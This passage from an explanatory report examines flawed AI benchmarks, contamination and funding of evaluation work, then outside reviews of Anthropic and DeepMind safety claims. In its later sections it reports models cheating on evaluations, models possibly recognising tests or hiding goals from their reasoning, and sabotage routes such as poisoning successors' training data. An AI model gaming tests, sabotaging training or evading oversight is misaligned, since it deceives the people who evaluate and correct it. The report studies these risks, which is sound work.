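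The audit covered 138 problems that models had failed. Tests that reject correct answers cause failures, so they are overrepresented in this sample, and its 59.4% fault rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The audit established faults in 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16.4%. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. The faulty tasks may therefore explain much of the slowdown.

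The engineers in the audit didn't review the other 362 problems, because o3 consistently passed their tests. Those tests are therefore possible to pass, but some could accept bad fixes, which would have been counted as successes for o3.

### Models that had seen the answers

OpenAI also found that models had learned some of the solutions in training. It first noticed this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that was not in the task description. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

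The company then tested whether GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had memorized the tasks. It had GPT-5 question each model about every task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one Django task when given only the task's identification number.

GPT-5 had the answers, so it could have leaked them. OpenAI used another model to check for such leaks and reviewed its published examples by hand. Those examples are good evidence of contamination in all three companies' models, but we can't tell from them how many points it added to each score.

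In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same, though it could not make them. It had a conflict of interest, because its models competed on the test and a company can gain by discrediting a benchmark on which its rivals do well. Its audit also started with o3's failures, where errors in the test had lowered its own model's score. But the audit was embarrassing for OpenAI, which had created SWE-bench Verified, and the first contaminated model it cited was OpenAI's own. Outsiders can also check the pylint and SymPy examples, since the code is public.

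### Fixes that pass the tests and fail the maintainers

METR looked at the errors that OpenAI's selection would have missed. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests. The figure accounts for inconsistency between maintainers. According to the technology news site The Decoder, four experienced developers reviewed 296 contributions. Many of the rejections were for failing to solve the underlying problem, not for style.

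The AI agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, had only one try, while a human programmer would normally revise a fix after feedback. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do. Still, anyone who took a score of 60% to mean that a model could resolve 60% of real issues would have been badly wrong.

SWE-bench Verified rejected some good fixes and accepted many poor ones. These errors partly cancel out in the overall score, but that doesn't help someone who needs to know what a particular model can do unaided.

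### The replacement

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI in which it had found much less contamination. It withdrew the recommendation four and a half months later, on 8 July 2026. OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.6 Sol at the time, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

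Over eight months, the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's software flagged 286 of the tasks as suspicious, and two groups then reviewed them. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, then a researcher made the final decision. That review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. Neither review covered the unflagged tasks, so the true number could be higher.

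Models had passed some of the tasks that the engineers counted as broken. If they had passed none, their scores could not have exceeded 65.9%, but they had already reached 80.3%. Some broken tasks are too easy to pass because their tests can accept an incomplete fix. For 9.4% of the benchmark, this was the label the engineers chose most often, but passing all of those tasks would raise the maximum score only to 75.3%. Models must therefore have passed some of the other broken tasks by guessing what the hidden tests required, or perhaps by remembering it, so a pass on such a task is about as uninformative as a failure.

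The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), another user of the test, reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it found several faults in the software it used to run the evaluations and contributed fixes. It also checked its setup by reproducing the score that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. This is a useful check on whether two groups are running the test in the same way, but it can miss faulty tasks, which would give both groups the same wrong result.

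### Wrong answers in FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had a similar error rate but a different kind of fault. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built it with expert mathematicians, who wrote and vetted the problems. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and gets one point if the answer matches the stored one. If the stored answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no point.

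In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed on 12 June, after human review, and by then the share had grown to 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the details:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
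| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

If a perfect mathematician had lost the point on each of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4, they would have scored 62% on the original set. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* quotes Epoch's announcement as saying that scores rose across the board after the correction, while the models' rankings stayed broadly similar.

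A benchmark error that lowers every model's score by ten points doesn't change their ranking, so it matters less to someone choosing between two models than to someone asking whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. The error could keep every score below the threshold even if some models have actually crossed it.

Epoch found these errors in its own benchmark. Few others could have, because Epoch has published only twelve of the problems, to keep the rest out of training data. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, so it was better placed than other companies to notice a wrong answer. Anyone can inspect SWE-bench's tasks, but models can also be trained on them. A benchmark owner who wants both secrecy and outside checking would have to show the private problems to reviewers it trusts.

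### METR's curve

The *AI 2027* forecasters built on METR's time horizons, which rate AI systems by the length of task they can handle. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had made the strongest recent models look better than they were. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the mistake.

For each model, METR fits a curve to its results on about 230 tasks. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

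1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR meant to choose the values that best fitted the data, but its code also subtracted a penalty of *β*², which made every curve flatter than the data warranted.

Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, and few tasks in the set are much longer. Its 50% horizon is then 2 × 4^(1/*β*) hours, which is 8 hours when *β* = 1. If the penalty flattens the curve to *β* = 0.8 and the curve still goes through the same point, the horizon grows to 11.3 hours, although the model performs no better.

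The effect was smaller in practice. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The penalty tended to shorten weak models' horizons instead, so the mistake also made progress look somewhat faster than it was. It generally made 80% horizons too short, and *AI 2027* extrapolated from those.

METR did not say who noticed the mistake. It could have been an outsider, because the code and data are public, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes. A LessWrong post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, had reanalysed the data and found that four differently shaped trends fitted it equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR's staff replied in detail and agreed with some of the post. But the post used a new statistical model instead of checking METR's line by line, and did not report the penalty.

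In the replies, a statistician who works with METR was surprised that critics said so little about tasks whose length was only a guess. By his recollection, people had actually completed only about five of the 30 longest. METR's March post tried to measure this and several other weaknesses, and some of them turned out to matter more than the mistake:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
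|---|---|
| Remove the penalty | Down by up to 20% |
| Fit another reasonable curve | Down by up to 35% |
| Allow for errors in task lengths | Perhaps down 30%, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |
| Leave out tasks that are public | Little change for most; down 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Choose different tasks | Often up or down by a factor of two |

The 40% drop for Claude Opus 4.6, from about 12 hours to just over 7, could have been a sign of contamination. METR asked Anthropic, which said it had not trained the model on the public tasks, but METR could not check the training data itself. METR also ran simple checks and found no sign of memorised answers. It suspects that a handful of tasks that suited the model caused the drop.

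### Customers, insurers and public buyers

The organisations that made these corrections all had technical staff and a direct use for the scores. Many more people rely on the scores but cannot check them. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, argued that every purchase or release decision that cited the benchmark that year rested on faulty data. The claim is sweeping, and the company has an interest in how people choose software, but a buyer comparing two coding tools could easily have looked at the scores.

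No correction to SWE-bench, FrontierMath or the time horizons is known to have come from a customer, an insurer or a public buyer. Some may have applied pressure privately, since contracts are often confidential. In principle, these groups have plenty of influence. A bank could insist on seeing test results before it signs a contract, an insurer could refuse to cover losses from a model that nobody outside the company had assessed, and a government could make independent testing a condition of sale.

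Even then, they would be protecting themselves. A customer who finds that a tool doesn't work as promised can ask for a refund or switch suppliers without anyone correcting the paper that contained the promise. Bayer and Amgen did much the same with discoveries they couldn't repeat. A contract would help other readers only if it required the supplier to publish its corrections.

Customers are good at noticing failures that are frequent and expensive for them. If a coding tool breaks one build in ten, the programmers will know within a day. But if a model does something seriously harmful once in 100,000 uses, and 100 companies use it 10,000 times each, there will be about ten incidents. Around 90 of the companies will see none, and most of the others will see exactly one, which they could reasonably call a fluke. The pattern appears only if somebody collects the reports, and a company that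 has just had an embarrassing accident may not want to share it.

Some harms also appear long after the purchase, or fall on people who never bought anything. A security hole in AI-written code may exist for years before a criminal finds it. If a model helps someone make a weapon, the customer is unlikely to be among the victims. An insurer has more reason than a buyer to think about such cases, because it may have to pay for them. But insurers normally set prices from past claims, and there are hardly any for new or very rare harms.

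Customers also have little reason to complain when a test underestimates a model, since a firm that buys a coding assistant benefits if it is much more capable than its score suggested. But when a company is deciding whether the same model could break into other people's computers, underestimating it is more dangerous than overestimating it.

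## The Unjournal and the funders: paying for public evaluation

Funders decide whether research happens, while customers see it only once it is finished. Before awarding a grant, a funder can favour applicants who have admitted past mistakes, and require a dated analysis plan and a promise to release data and code. Afterwards, it can commission outside reviews, pay a second team to repeat the main experiment, or refuse to renew the grant.

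Funders have used several of these powers, as the NHLBI did with its heart trials and DARPA with the SCORE replications. But the official who picked a project may not want to hear that it failed, and only grantees who can't get the money elsewhere will worry about losing a renewal.

### A few large donors

Many non-profits may have few places to seek funding other than Coefficient Giving. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Coefficient's 2025 grants for AI safety at $409 million. Longview gave $60 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) $35 million and Macroscopic $30 million. Coefficient gave 77% of the four funders' total, but its share of all AI safety spending is lower, because governments and companies' own safety teams also spend money on it.

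Manifund calls many of its figures best guesses and counts some money twice when one funder gives through another. Its figure for Coefficient in 2025 alone is about twice what Transformer had counted since January 2024, so the two probably define the field differently. Coefficient would still account for 62% of the four funders' total if Manifund's figure for it were halved. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that SFF gave about $34 million to 89 organisations, with 86% (roughly $29 million) going to AI.

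The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* predicted that Coefficient would more than double its giving in 2026 and that Macroscopic would more than triple its giving. It said Longview had probably tripled its giving already. If Coefficient's giving exactly doubled, Macroscopic's and Longview's exactly tripled, and SFF's stayed the same, Coefficient would still provide 73% of the total.

Having several funders doesn't make a research group independent if those funders all support the same groups. FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the organization's main supporters. Schmidt Sciences also contributed to the AI Safety Fund, a pool of over $10 million whose other backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement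 of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

A dominant funder could raise standards quickly. If Coefficient required every grantee to publish failed experiments, most of the non-profits it supports would have to comply, without a new law or changes in journal policy. The same dominance gives critics more reason to keep quiet, because they have few other places to apply for grants and may never find out whether their criticism contributed to a rejection.

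Funding tied to AI companies is a second worry. The bulletin's compiler expects the OpenAI Foundation, which owns part of OpenAI, to start giving a lot. Forum commenters have warned that donations from Anthropic's founders and staff could favour Anthropic. These ties are reasons to expect bias, but they don't show how often it happens. Coefficient's support for AxBench shows that a large funder will sometimes pay for research that produces unfavourable results about a method it has backed.

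### How the Unjournal works

The Unjournal is a non-profit, started in mid-2022, that pays experts to evaluate research in public. It never accepts or rejects papers, most of which are in economics and social science. It relies on some of the same funders as the safety field. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026), a study done with the Unjournal, lists SFF, the Long Term Future Fund and EA Funds as funders. In its *Grant Proposal*, the Unjournal asks Coefficient to support the same line of work.

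According to The Unjournal's *Mapping evaluation workflow*, authors can submit a paper, or the managers can choose one and ask permission. For working papers in prestigious series, such as that of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, the managers tell the authors but don't need their consent. This is an advantage over the Alignment Journal, which can question only people who submit.

An evaluation manager then recruits evaluators, usually two per paper, who assess the paper as it stands. The authors see the evaluations without the evaluators' names and have two weeks to reply. The Unjournal then publishes the evaluations, the reply and the manager's summary, each with a permanent identifier so that others can cite it. Evaluators may sign or stay anonymous.

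The Unjournal advertises a total turnaround of 7–10 weeks, compared with more than 24 months at a traditional journal. This comparison overstates its speed advantage, because the journal figure includes repeated rejections and long revisions, while the Unjournal doesn't ask for revisions.

The Unjournal's *Guidelines for evaluators* ask for nine numbers. Seven are percentiles, covering:

- overall quality;
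- claims and evidence;
- methods;
- contribution to knowledge;
- logic and communication;
- openness and replicability;
- relevance to global priorities.

Evaluators compare the paper with all the serious research in the area that they have read in the past three years. Each score has a 90% credible interval, a range that the evaluator thinks is 90% likely to contain the true value. A methods score of 70 with an interval of 50 to 85 means that the paper probably has better methods than about 70% of that research, but could plausibly be no better than average. Separate scores give funders more information than a rejection would. For example, a funder who sees a low score for methods and a high one for relevance might pay for a better study of the same question.

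The last two ratings, each from 0 to 5, are for the kind of journal the paper deserves and the kind it will probably get into. Readers can later compare the second rating with where the paper was published, a check that few referees face.

Under its guidelines, the Unjournal may also let early-career researchers delay or veto a very negative evaluation. This protects people who have not yet established a reputation, but it makes the public record more favorable than the evaluators' judgments.

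The Unjournal pays first-time evaluators $200, half of it for being prompt, and experienced ones $300 to $400, according to its *For prospective evaluators*. It aimed for an average of $450, including prizes, until funding concerns led it to lower the target to $350 in August 2025. This is modest pay, given that economists report spending about a day on a referee report, and it is well below what the Alignment Journal plans to offer.

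The Unjournal's *Why pay evaluators (reviewers)?* argues that payment can also make reviews fairer. Unpaid reviewers may be doing an editor a favour, seeking citations or retaliating against a rival. A paid reviewer who wants more work has a reason to write what the managers find useful. The managers' judgement then matters a great deal, but anyone can read the evaluations and disagree with the managers.

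### Do authors change their papers?

The Unjournal's *Do authors update their papers after Unjournal evaluations?* (2026) tracks 57 evaluations. Sixteen led to a formal written reply. Five papers show clear evidence of substantive changes in response to the evaluations, and for another seven, the authors said they planned to make such changes.

According to The Unjournal's *Did Authors Respond to Unjournal Evaluations?* (2026), its staff had assessed only 22 of the 57 papers for changes. If none of the other 35 changed, 9% of the papers clearly changed. If the 35 changed at the same rate as the 22, the figure is 23%. The true figure could lie outside that range, but staff may well have started with the papers where they had heard from the authors, which would make 23% too high. They also have an interest in finding that their work matters.

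Authors revise working papers anyway, so the changes in a new version may have nothing to do with the evaluation. The Unjournal therefore had Claude Opus 4.6 compare old and new versions of eight papers that had changed noticeably. For the median paper, the model attributed 22% of the major changes to the evaluators. It couldn't see figures or tables, and it could only guess why the authors made each change.

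The Unjournal's *Authors on Unjournal evaluations* (2026) reports a survey that eight authors answered. They ranked the evaluations against other feedback they had received, giving percentiles from 30 to 90, with an average of 59. Their most common complaint was timing. Several evaluations arrived after a journal had accepted the paper, when it was too late for anything but cosmetic changes.

One author also saw little to gain from taking part. Ordinary peer review is hard work, but it ends in a publication and journals usually keep the criticism private, whereas The Unjournal makes the criticism public and offers no publication. The Unjournal replies that unbiased evaluations can't lower readers' opinions on average. That is correct, but a young economist is still right to be nervous if a small drop in her reputation would lose her a job and an equally likely rise of the same size would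 bring her nothing.

### The post that nobody evaluated

In April 2026 the Unjournal asked its team and several outside experts where it could be useful in AI. It had followed AI safety and governance for more than a year without settling on a strategy, according to its *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026). Its *Response Synthesis* (2026) summarises the nine replies. Most favoured research on jobs and the economy, and few supported a move into technical safety.

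David Manheim was "very much opposed" to the Unjournal competing with venues that already cover technical safety. But he suggested fast reviews of forum posts and of documents that nobody peer reviews, such as model cards. Companies make many of their safety claims in model cards, so reviewing them would probably bring the Unjournal into technical safety anyway.

The Unjournal also asked whether it should evaluate a widely read post by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, argued in October 2025 that one of the main ways of improving AI was about to become too expensive. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers can also improve answers by letting the finished model think for longer. Ord compared the three:

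| Step | Evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On an OpenAI chart, 100 times more thinking raises a score on a maths contest from about 20% to 80% | Thinking needs two powers of ten |
| 2 | On the matching chart, 100 times more RL raises it only from about 33% to 66% | RL needs four powers of ten, or 10,000 times more, to go from 20% to 80% |
| 3 | Two outside estimates equate 100 times more training with about 1,000 times more thinking | A jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 equals three powers of ten of thinking |
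| 4 | RL needs twice as many powers of ten as thinking | The same jump needs 1,000,000 times more RL |

Developers could at first scale up RL with little effect on total training compute because they started with so little of it. By July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that the company was using as much computing power on RL as on pre-training. From that point, using ten times more RL multiplies the total by (1 + 10)/2, or 5.5, and using a million times more is infeasible. Ord concluded that RL was "nearing its effective limit".

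The million is a fragile number. If a jump equals 10^*k* times more thinking, and RL needs *s* times as many powers of ten, then RL has to grow by a factor of

10^(*sk*).

Ord used *s* = 2 and *k* = 3. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, so he had to judge the scale by eye. His reading of 33% to 66% gives *s* = 1.8, which lowers the answer to about 285,000. With *s* = 1.5 and *k* = 2.5, the answer is only 5,600. A later OpenAI chart supports step 2 better, since it shows the score rising from 26% to 88% over four powers of ten, but step 3 depends on rough estimates that may not apply to RL.

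Even 5,600 times more RL would multiply the total training cost by about 2,800, so Ord's practical conclusion would hold despite fairly large errors in his arithmetic. Better methods are more likely to undermine it, because he assumed that RL would stay as inefficient as it was in OpenAI's charts. The Unjournal's discussion page lists later experiments in which the maximum gain from RL changed with the training recipe.

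David Reinstein, the Unjournal's founder, had already asked several AI systems to audit the post. They rated it plausible and found no major errors, but one GPT model assigned only a 20–50% probability to claims including the million-fold figure and the nearby limit. Reinstein was less sure about human evaluators, who sometimes turn down an assignment or don't follow through. Manheim, one of the people who replied to the Unjournal, had already published a critique of Ord's argument, so he clearly knew the subject but could hardly have been a neutral evaluator.

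The replies to the Unjournal ranged from "moment passed" to a suggestion that it hurry and be first. Ord wrote on 29 April that he welcomed a more formal analysis, that his own had been very quick, and that he wouldn't take part. He also gave a much milder version of his view. He thought about 60% of the speed of progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 came from more computing power and 40% from everything else. If half of the contribution from computing power disappears, progress continues at 70% of its old speed (30% + 40%), unless something else makes up the difference.

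That clarification would have helped everyone who read the post as saying that progress was about to stop. It came out because the Unjournal asked, before any evaluator had started work. As of 7 June 2026 the organisation was still undecided, and no evaluation seems to have appeared since. Oxford's repository labels *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* (2025) "Not peer reviewed".

### GPT-5 Pro as an extra evaluator

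AI evaluators don't turn down assignments. Klotzbücher and colleagues gave GPT-5 Pro the same rubric as the Unjournal's experts and one attempt at each paper. They compared the overall ratings for 45 papers that both had evaluated:

| | One human and another | GPT-5 Pro and the human average |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Ordinary (Pearson) correlation | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Average gap, in percentile points | 11.0 | 10.3 |

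The first row favours the AI partly because it compares the AI with an average of several people, which is less noisy than one person's rating. If two humans correlate at *ρ* and the average covers *k* of them, multiplying the AI's correlation by √((1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)/*k*) makes it comparable with the human figure. With *k* at 1.9, this lowers the AI's correlation from 0.52 to 0.44, almost the same as the human figure. The margins of error are wide because there are so few papers.

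Klotzbücher and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 Pro is comparable to an additional expert, but ordinary correlation supports this less well than rank correlation does. Rank correlation considers only the order of the papers, while ordinary correlation also takes account of how far apart the ratings are. On ordinary correlation, the humans agreed with each other much better than the AI agreed with them. GPT-5 Pro kept its ratings closer to the middle and rated papers 6.4 points higher on average. It would therefore be least helpful for spotting terrible papers, which is where a funder most needs help.

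The humans weren't a perfect standard either. Their ratings of openness and replicability, which should be among the easier things to check, had almost no correlation (−0.03).

In its written comments, GPT-5 Pro raised nearly all the experts' main concerns on some papers and missed important ones on others. Another OpenAI model matched the comments to the experts' concerns. The papers came from social science, and some may have been in GPT-5 Pro's training data, so the results may not carry over to a new paper on AI safety. Klotzbücher and colleagues recommend using AI to supplement human review, partly because authors could hide instructions to an AI reviewer in a manuscript.

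### What outside experts would cost

An Effective Altruism Forum post that urged organisations to "play ball" proposed in May 2026 that they could also commission reviews themselves. It suggested that experts review the research plan as well as the draft, since an early objection can save months of work. The example was METR's time horizons. A reviewer of the plan might well have questioned tasks whose lengths were guesses. The faulty penalty was in the code, so someone reviewing the draft would probably have missed it.

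A mathematician replied that the ten-day turnaround offered by one commercial service was too good to be true. Reviewers in his field get 60 to 90 days, and the process usually takes at least six months. His last review took 10 to 15 hours, which he priced at $300 to $500, and he probably wouldn't have had a free weekend for it even with good pay. Another commenter shared an AI system's estimate that three reviewers would cost $1,600 to $4,200 at market rates. The proposal's author had also mistaken a paid review service for one run by a well-known academic publisher, so an organisation that buys reviews may need help judging the seller.

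Cost is the weakest of these objections. Two evaluations cost $700 at the Unjournal's current target rate. One per cent of FAR.AI's $30 million would buy more than 400 such pairs, far more than anyone could find qualified evaluators to write.

Delay is harder to fix, but the Unjournal's advisers had some sensible ideas. Lorenzo Pacchiardi suggested booking evaluators' time before choosing a paper, or asking an expert to spend one hour on a single crucial claim. For Ord's post, an hour on step 3 might have been enough to show readers how little they could rely on the million-fold figure. Several other advisers would publish as soon as one evaluation arrived, which is faster but leaves readers with one person's opinion.

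Neither idea creates more experts. Many of the people who know most about training frontier models work for the companies that build them, where confidentiality may prevent them from discussing the numbers that OpenAI left off its chart.

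## Outside reviews of safety claims by Anthropic and Google DeepMind

A company can privately show a reviewer the numbers it leaves out of its published documents. Anthropic did this for METR, which reviewed Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026. A risk report is a developer's published argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. In April 2026 another team reviewed a similar argument by Google DeepMind, but had to work almost entirely from public documents.

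| Review | Claim | Private material | Company's hold over the review | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | Full report, internal review, written answers, staff interview | Read it before publication; changed nothing | Agreed |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Full report, internal review, written answers | Could veto it; one point reworded | Agreed, but found some supporting claims weak |
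| April 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming | Almost none | Could comment on a draft | Found important gaps |
| May 2026 | Risk from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Survey questions, monitoring results, written answers | Could veto it; no redactions | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate |

### The first review of Anthropic

Anthropic's pilot report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own against its developer's intentions and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It examined nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

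For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft critique by its own stress-testing team, and sample data from its tests of the model's behaviour. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that Anthropic had no special reason to think the model's test results were misleading. METR published the checklist but was not allowed to publish Anthropic's answers.

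To check those answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time the review came out, and that person's account showed no substantial inconsistencies with the company's.

The checklist exposed a mistake. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. If training rewards or penalises what a model writes there, the text becomes a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of the report. A referee with only the manuscript could hardly have caught this, because its writers had misunderstood their own company's training.

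METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main reservation was that good behaviour in Anthropic's tests was less reassuring than the company claimed, because a model might have a bad goal without stating it in its reasoning, or might recognise that it was being tested. The final review listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, down from 6 and 17 in an earlier draft, mostly because Anthropic had dealt with the others.

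The Anthropic team wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that it largely agreed with METR and the internal reviewers but did not endorse every concern. It thought more discussion could have settled some disagreements but chose to publish without waiting for it.

Anthropic decided what to remove from the public report and asked METR whether the cuts were reasonable. METR thought they were. The only cuts that mattered to its conclusions concerned how Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 differed from earlier models, including an estimate of how much the effective computing power used in training had grown. At METR's suggestion, the public version disclosed that Anthropic had shared this estimate. Readers could therefore see that the argument depended on a number they didn't have, though METR couldn't verify it either.

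### Claude Opus 4.6 and its tests

Anthropic published a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, according to its policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), and METR officially started its review the next day. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and showed METR the five passages it had removed from the public version. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted all five removals but thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside.

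METR again agreed with the conclusion, but it had two major objections. It doubted that Anthropic's tests were sensitive enough to find misbehaviour, partly because the model might recognise an artificial scenario. METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs while measuring its time horizon, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although its checks on the two models weren't identical. It suspected that other misbehaviour of similar severity remained undiscovered. It was "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests.

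METR's other objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could *not* do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and METR doubted that such a small survey would pick up worrying new abilities.

Private access also lowered METR's confidence in some areas. Anthropic told METR that one published experiment had methodological problems and that the model's true score was probably lower. The lower score was mildly good news about that ability, but the problems made METR slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

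Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March. METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones from its review, along with one that private correspondence had already resolved. METR published its reviews of both versions and recommends reading the review of the original. The later review lists the dropped issues, so readers can see what Anthropic fixed.

### Could Claude replace a junior researcher?

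The May review took up the employee survey in more detail. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that neither Opus 4.6 nor any weaker Anthropic model was likely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The fear is that AI could speed up work on weapons, or on AI itself, faster than anyone could adapt. The argument went roughly as follows:

1. AI research is a good early indicator for other fields.
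2. Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating AI research, since it can't easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
3. The risk from automated research in any field is therefore very low.

Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer rule much out. For step 2, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on 16 of its employees. It asked them whether the model could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its surrounding software and tools.

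Three of the 16 participants first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five again and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic said the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises this evidence. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 employees would have ticked that box whether they thought the chance was 40% or one in a thousand, so their unanimous answer can't show that the risk is *very low*. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

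METR also thought the survey's wording might have nudged employees towards low answers. According to the title and opening line, the survey would help decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, one of Anthropic's higher risk levels. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

The second round of questions could have pushed answers the same way, since an employee may find it harder to defend an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form. METR read only summaries of these conversations, but had no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure. Even without pressure, the selection is a problem because nobody went back to the other 11 employees to check whether any had misread the question and given an answer that was too reassuring.

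Sixteen people is also a small group. Even if they had been a random sample of staff and had all said no, the Wilson formula that Navaie used for his pilot would allow for up to 19% of all staff saying yes. METR also doubted that people can judge such things accurately, because it had seen in its own randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity how hard it was to get reliable estimates.

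Better survey answers wouldn't have completed the argument, because ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the threat. Suppose AI systems did all the coding, experiments and analysis, while people only decided what to study. Research would not be fully automated, but it might be dramatically faster, and the same dangers could follow. METR also wanted an explicit argument for step 1. It thought AI research probably was an early indicator, but it lacked the expertise in areas such as biology and cybersecurity to check.

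METR concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested this and the model had been in public use for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

This is a sensible position for someone asking in May whether Opus 4.6 is dangerous. It does much less to justify releasing the model, since nobody can observe months of public use beforehand. A lack of public reports is also weak evidence about research that a company or government keeps secret.

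### What Anthropic supplied and what it changed

On 6 March Anthropic gave METR an unpublished supplement containing an internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring for signs of faster AI progress, the survey questions, and details of the follow-up conversations. It later sent an analysis of how its staff used the model, scores on a general index of AI capabilities, and examples of the model's mistakes. METR considered this meaningful evidence that the risk was lower, but still needed evidence from outside the company to call the risk very low.

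METR learned from the correspondence that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question, even when asked again. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different". In its statement about "none of the participants", Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. In fact, 15 employees put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one didn't say.

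METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April, and two finished reviews on 27 April. One judged the report as it stood, and the other judged it with the corrections METR expected Anthropic to make:

| METR's finding | Original review | Updated review |
|---|---|---|
| A missing answer counted as a no | Significant issue | Removed |
| The report omitted the word "modest" when describing the software improvements | Minor issue | Removed |
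| The survey's lowest option was "below 50%" | Significant issue | Significant issue |
| Research could speed up a lot without full automation | Significant issue | Significant issue |
| No argument that AI research is an early indicator | Significant issue | Significant issue |
| Does the report adequately support its conclusion? | No | No |
| Is the conclusion right? | Yes | Yes |

The expected corrections would make the report's description of the survey more accurate but add no evidence about the model. METR therefore kept its main finding and again recommended the original version to readers.

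### Checking DeepMind's argument

In 2025, DeepMind published a safety case for using Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. DeepMind argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by secretly scheming against its developers. This argument avoids the harder problem of proving that the model has good intentions.

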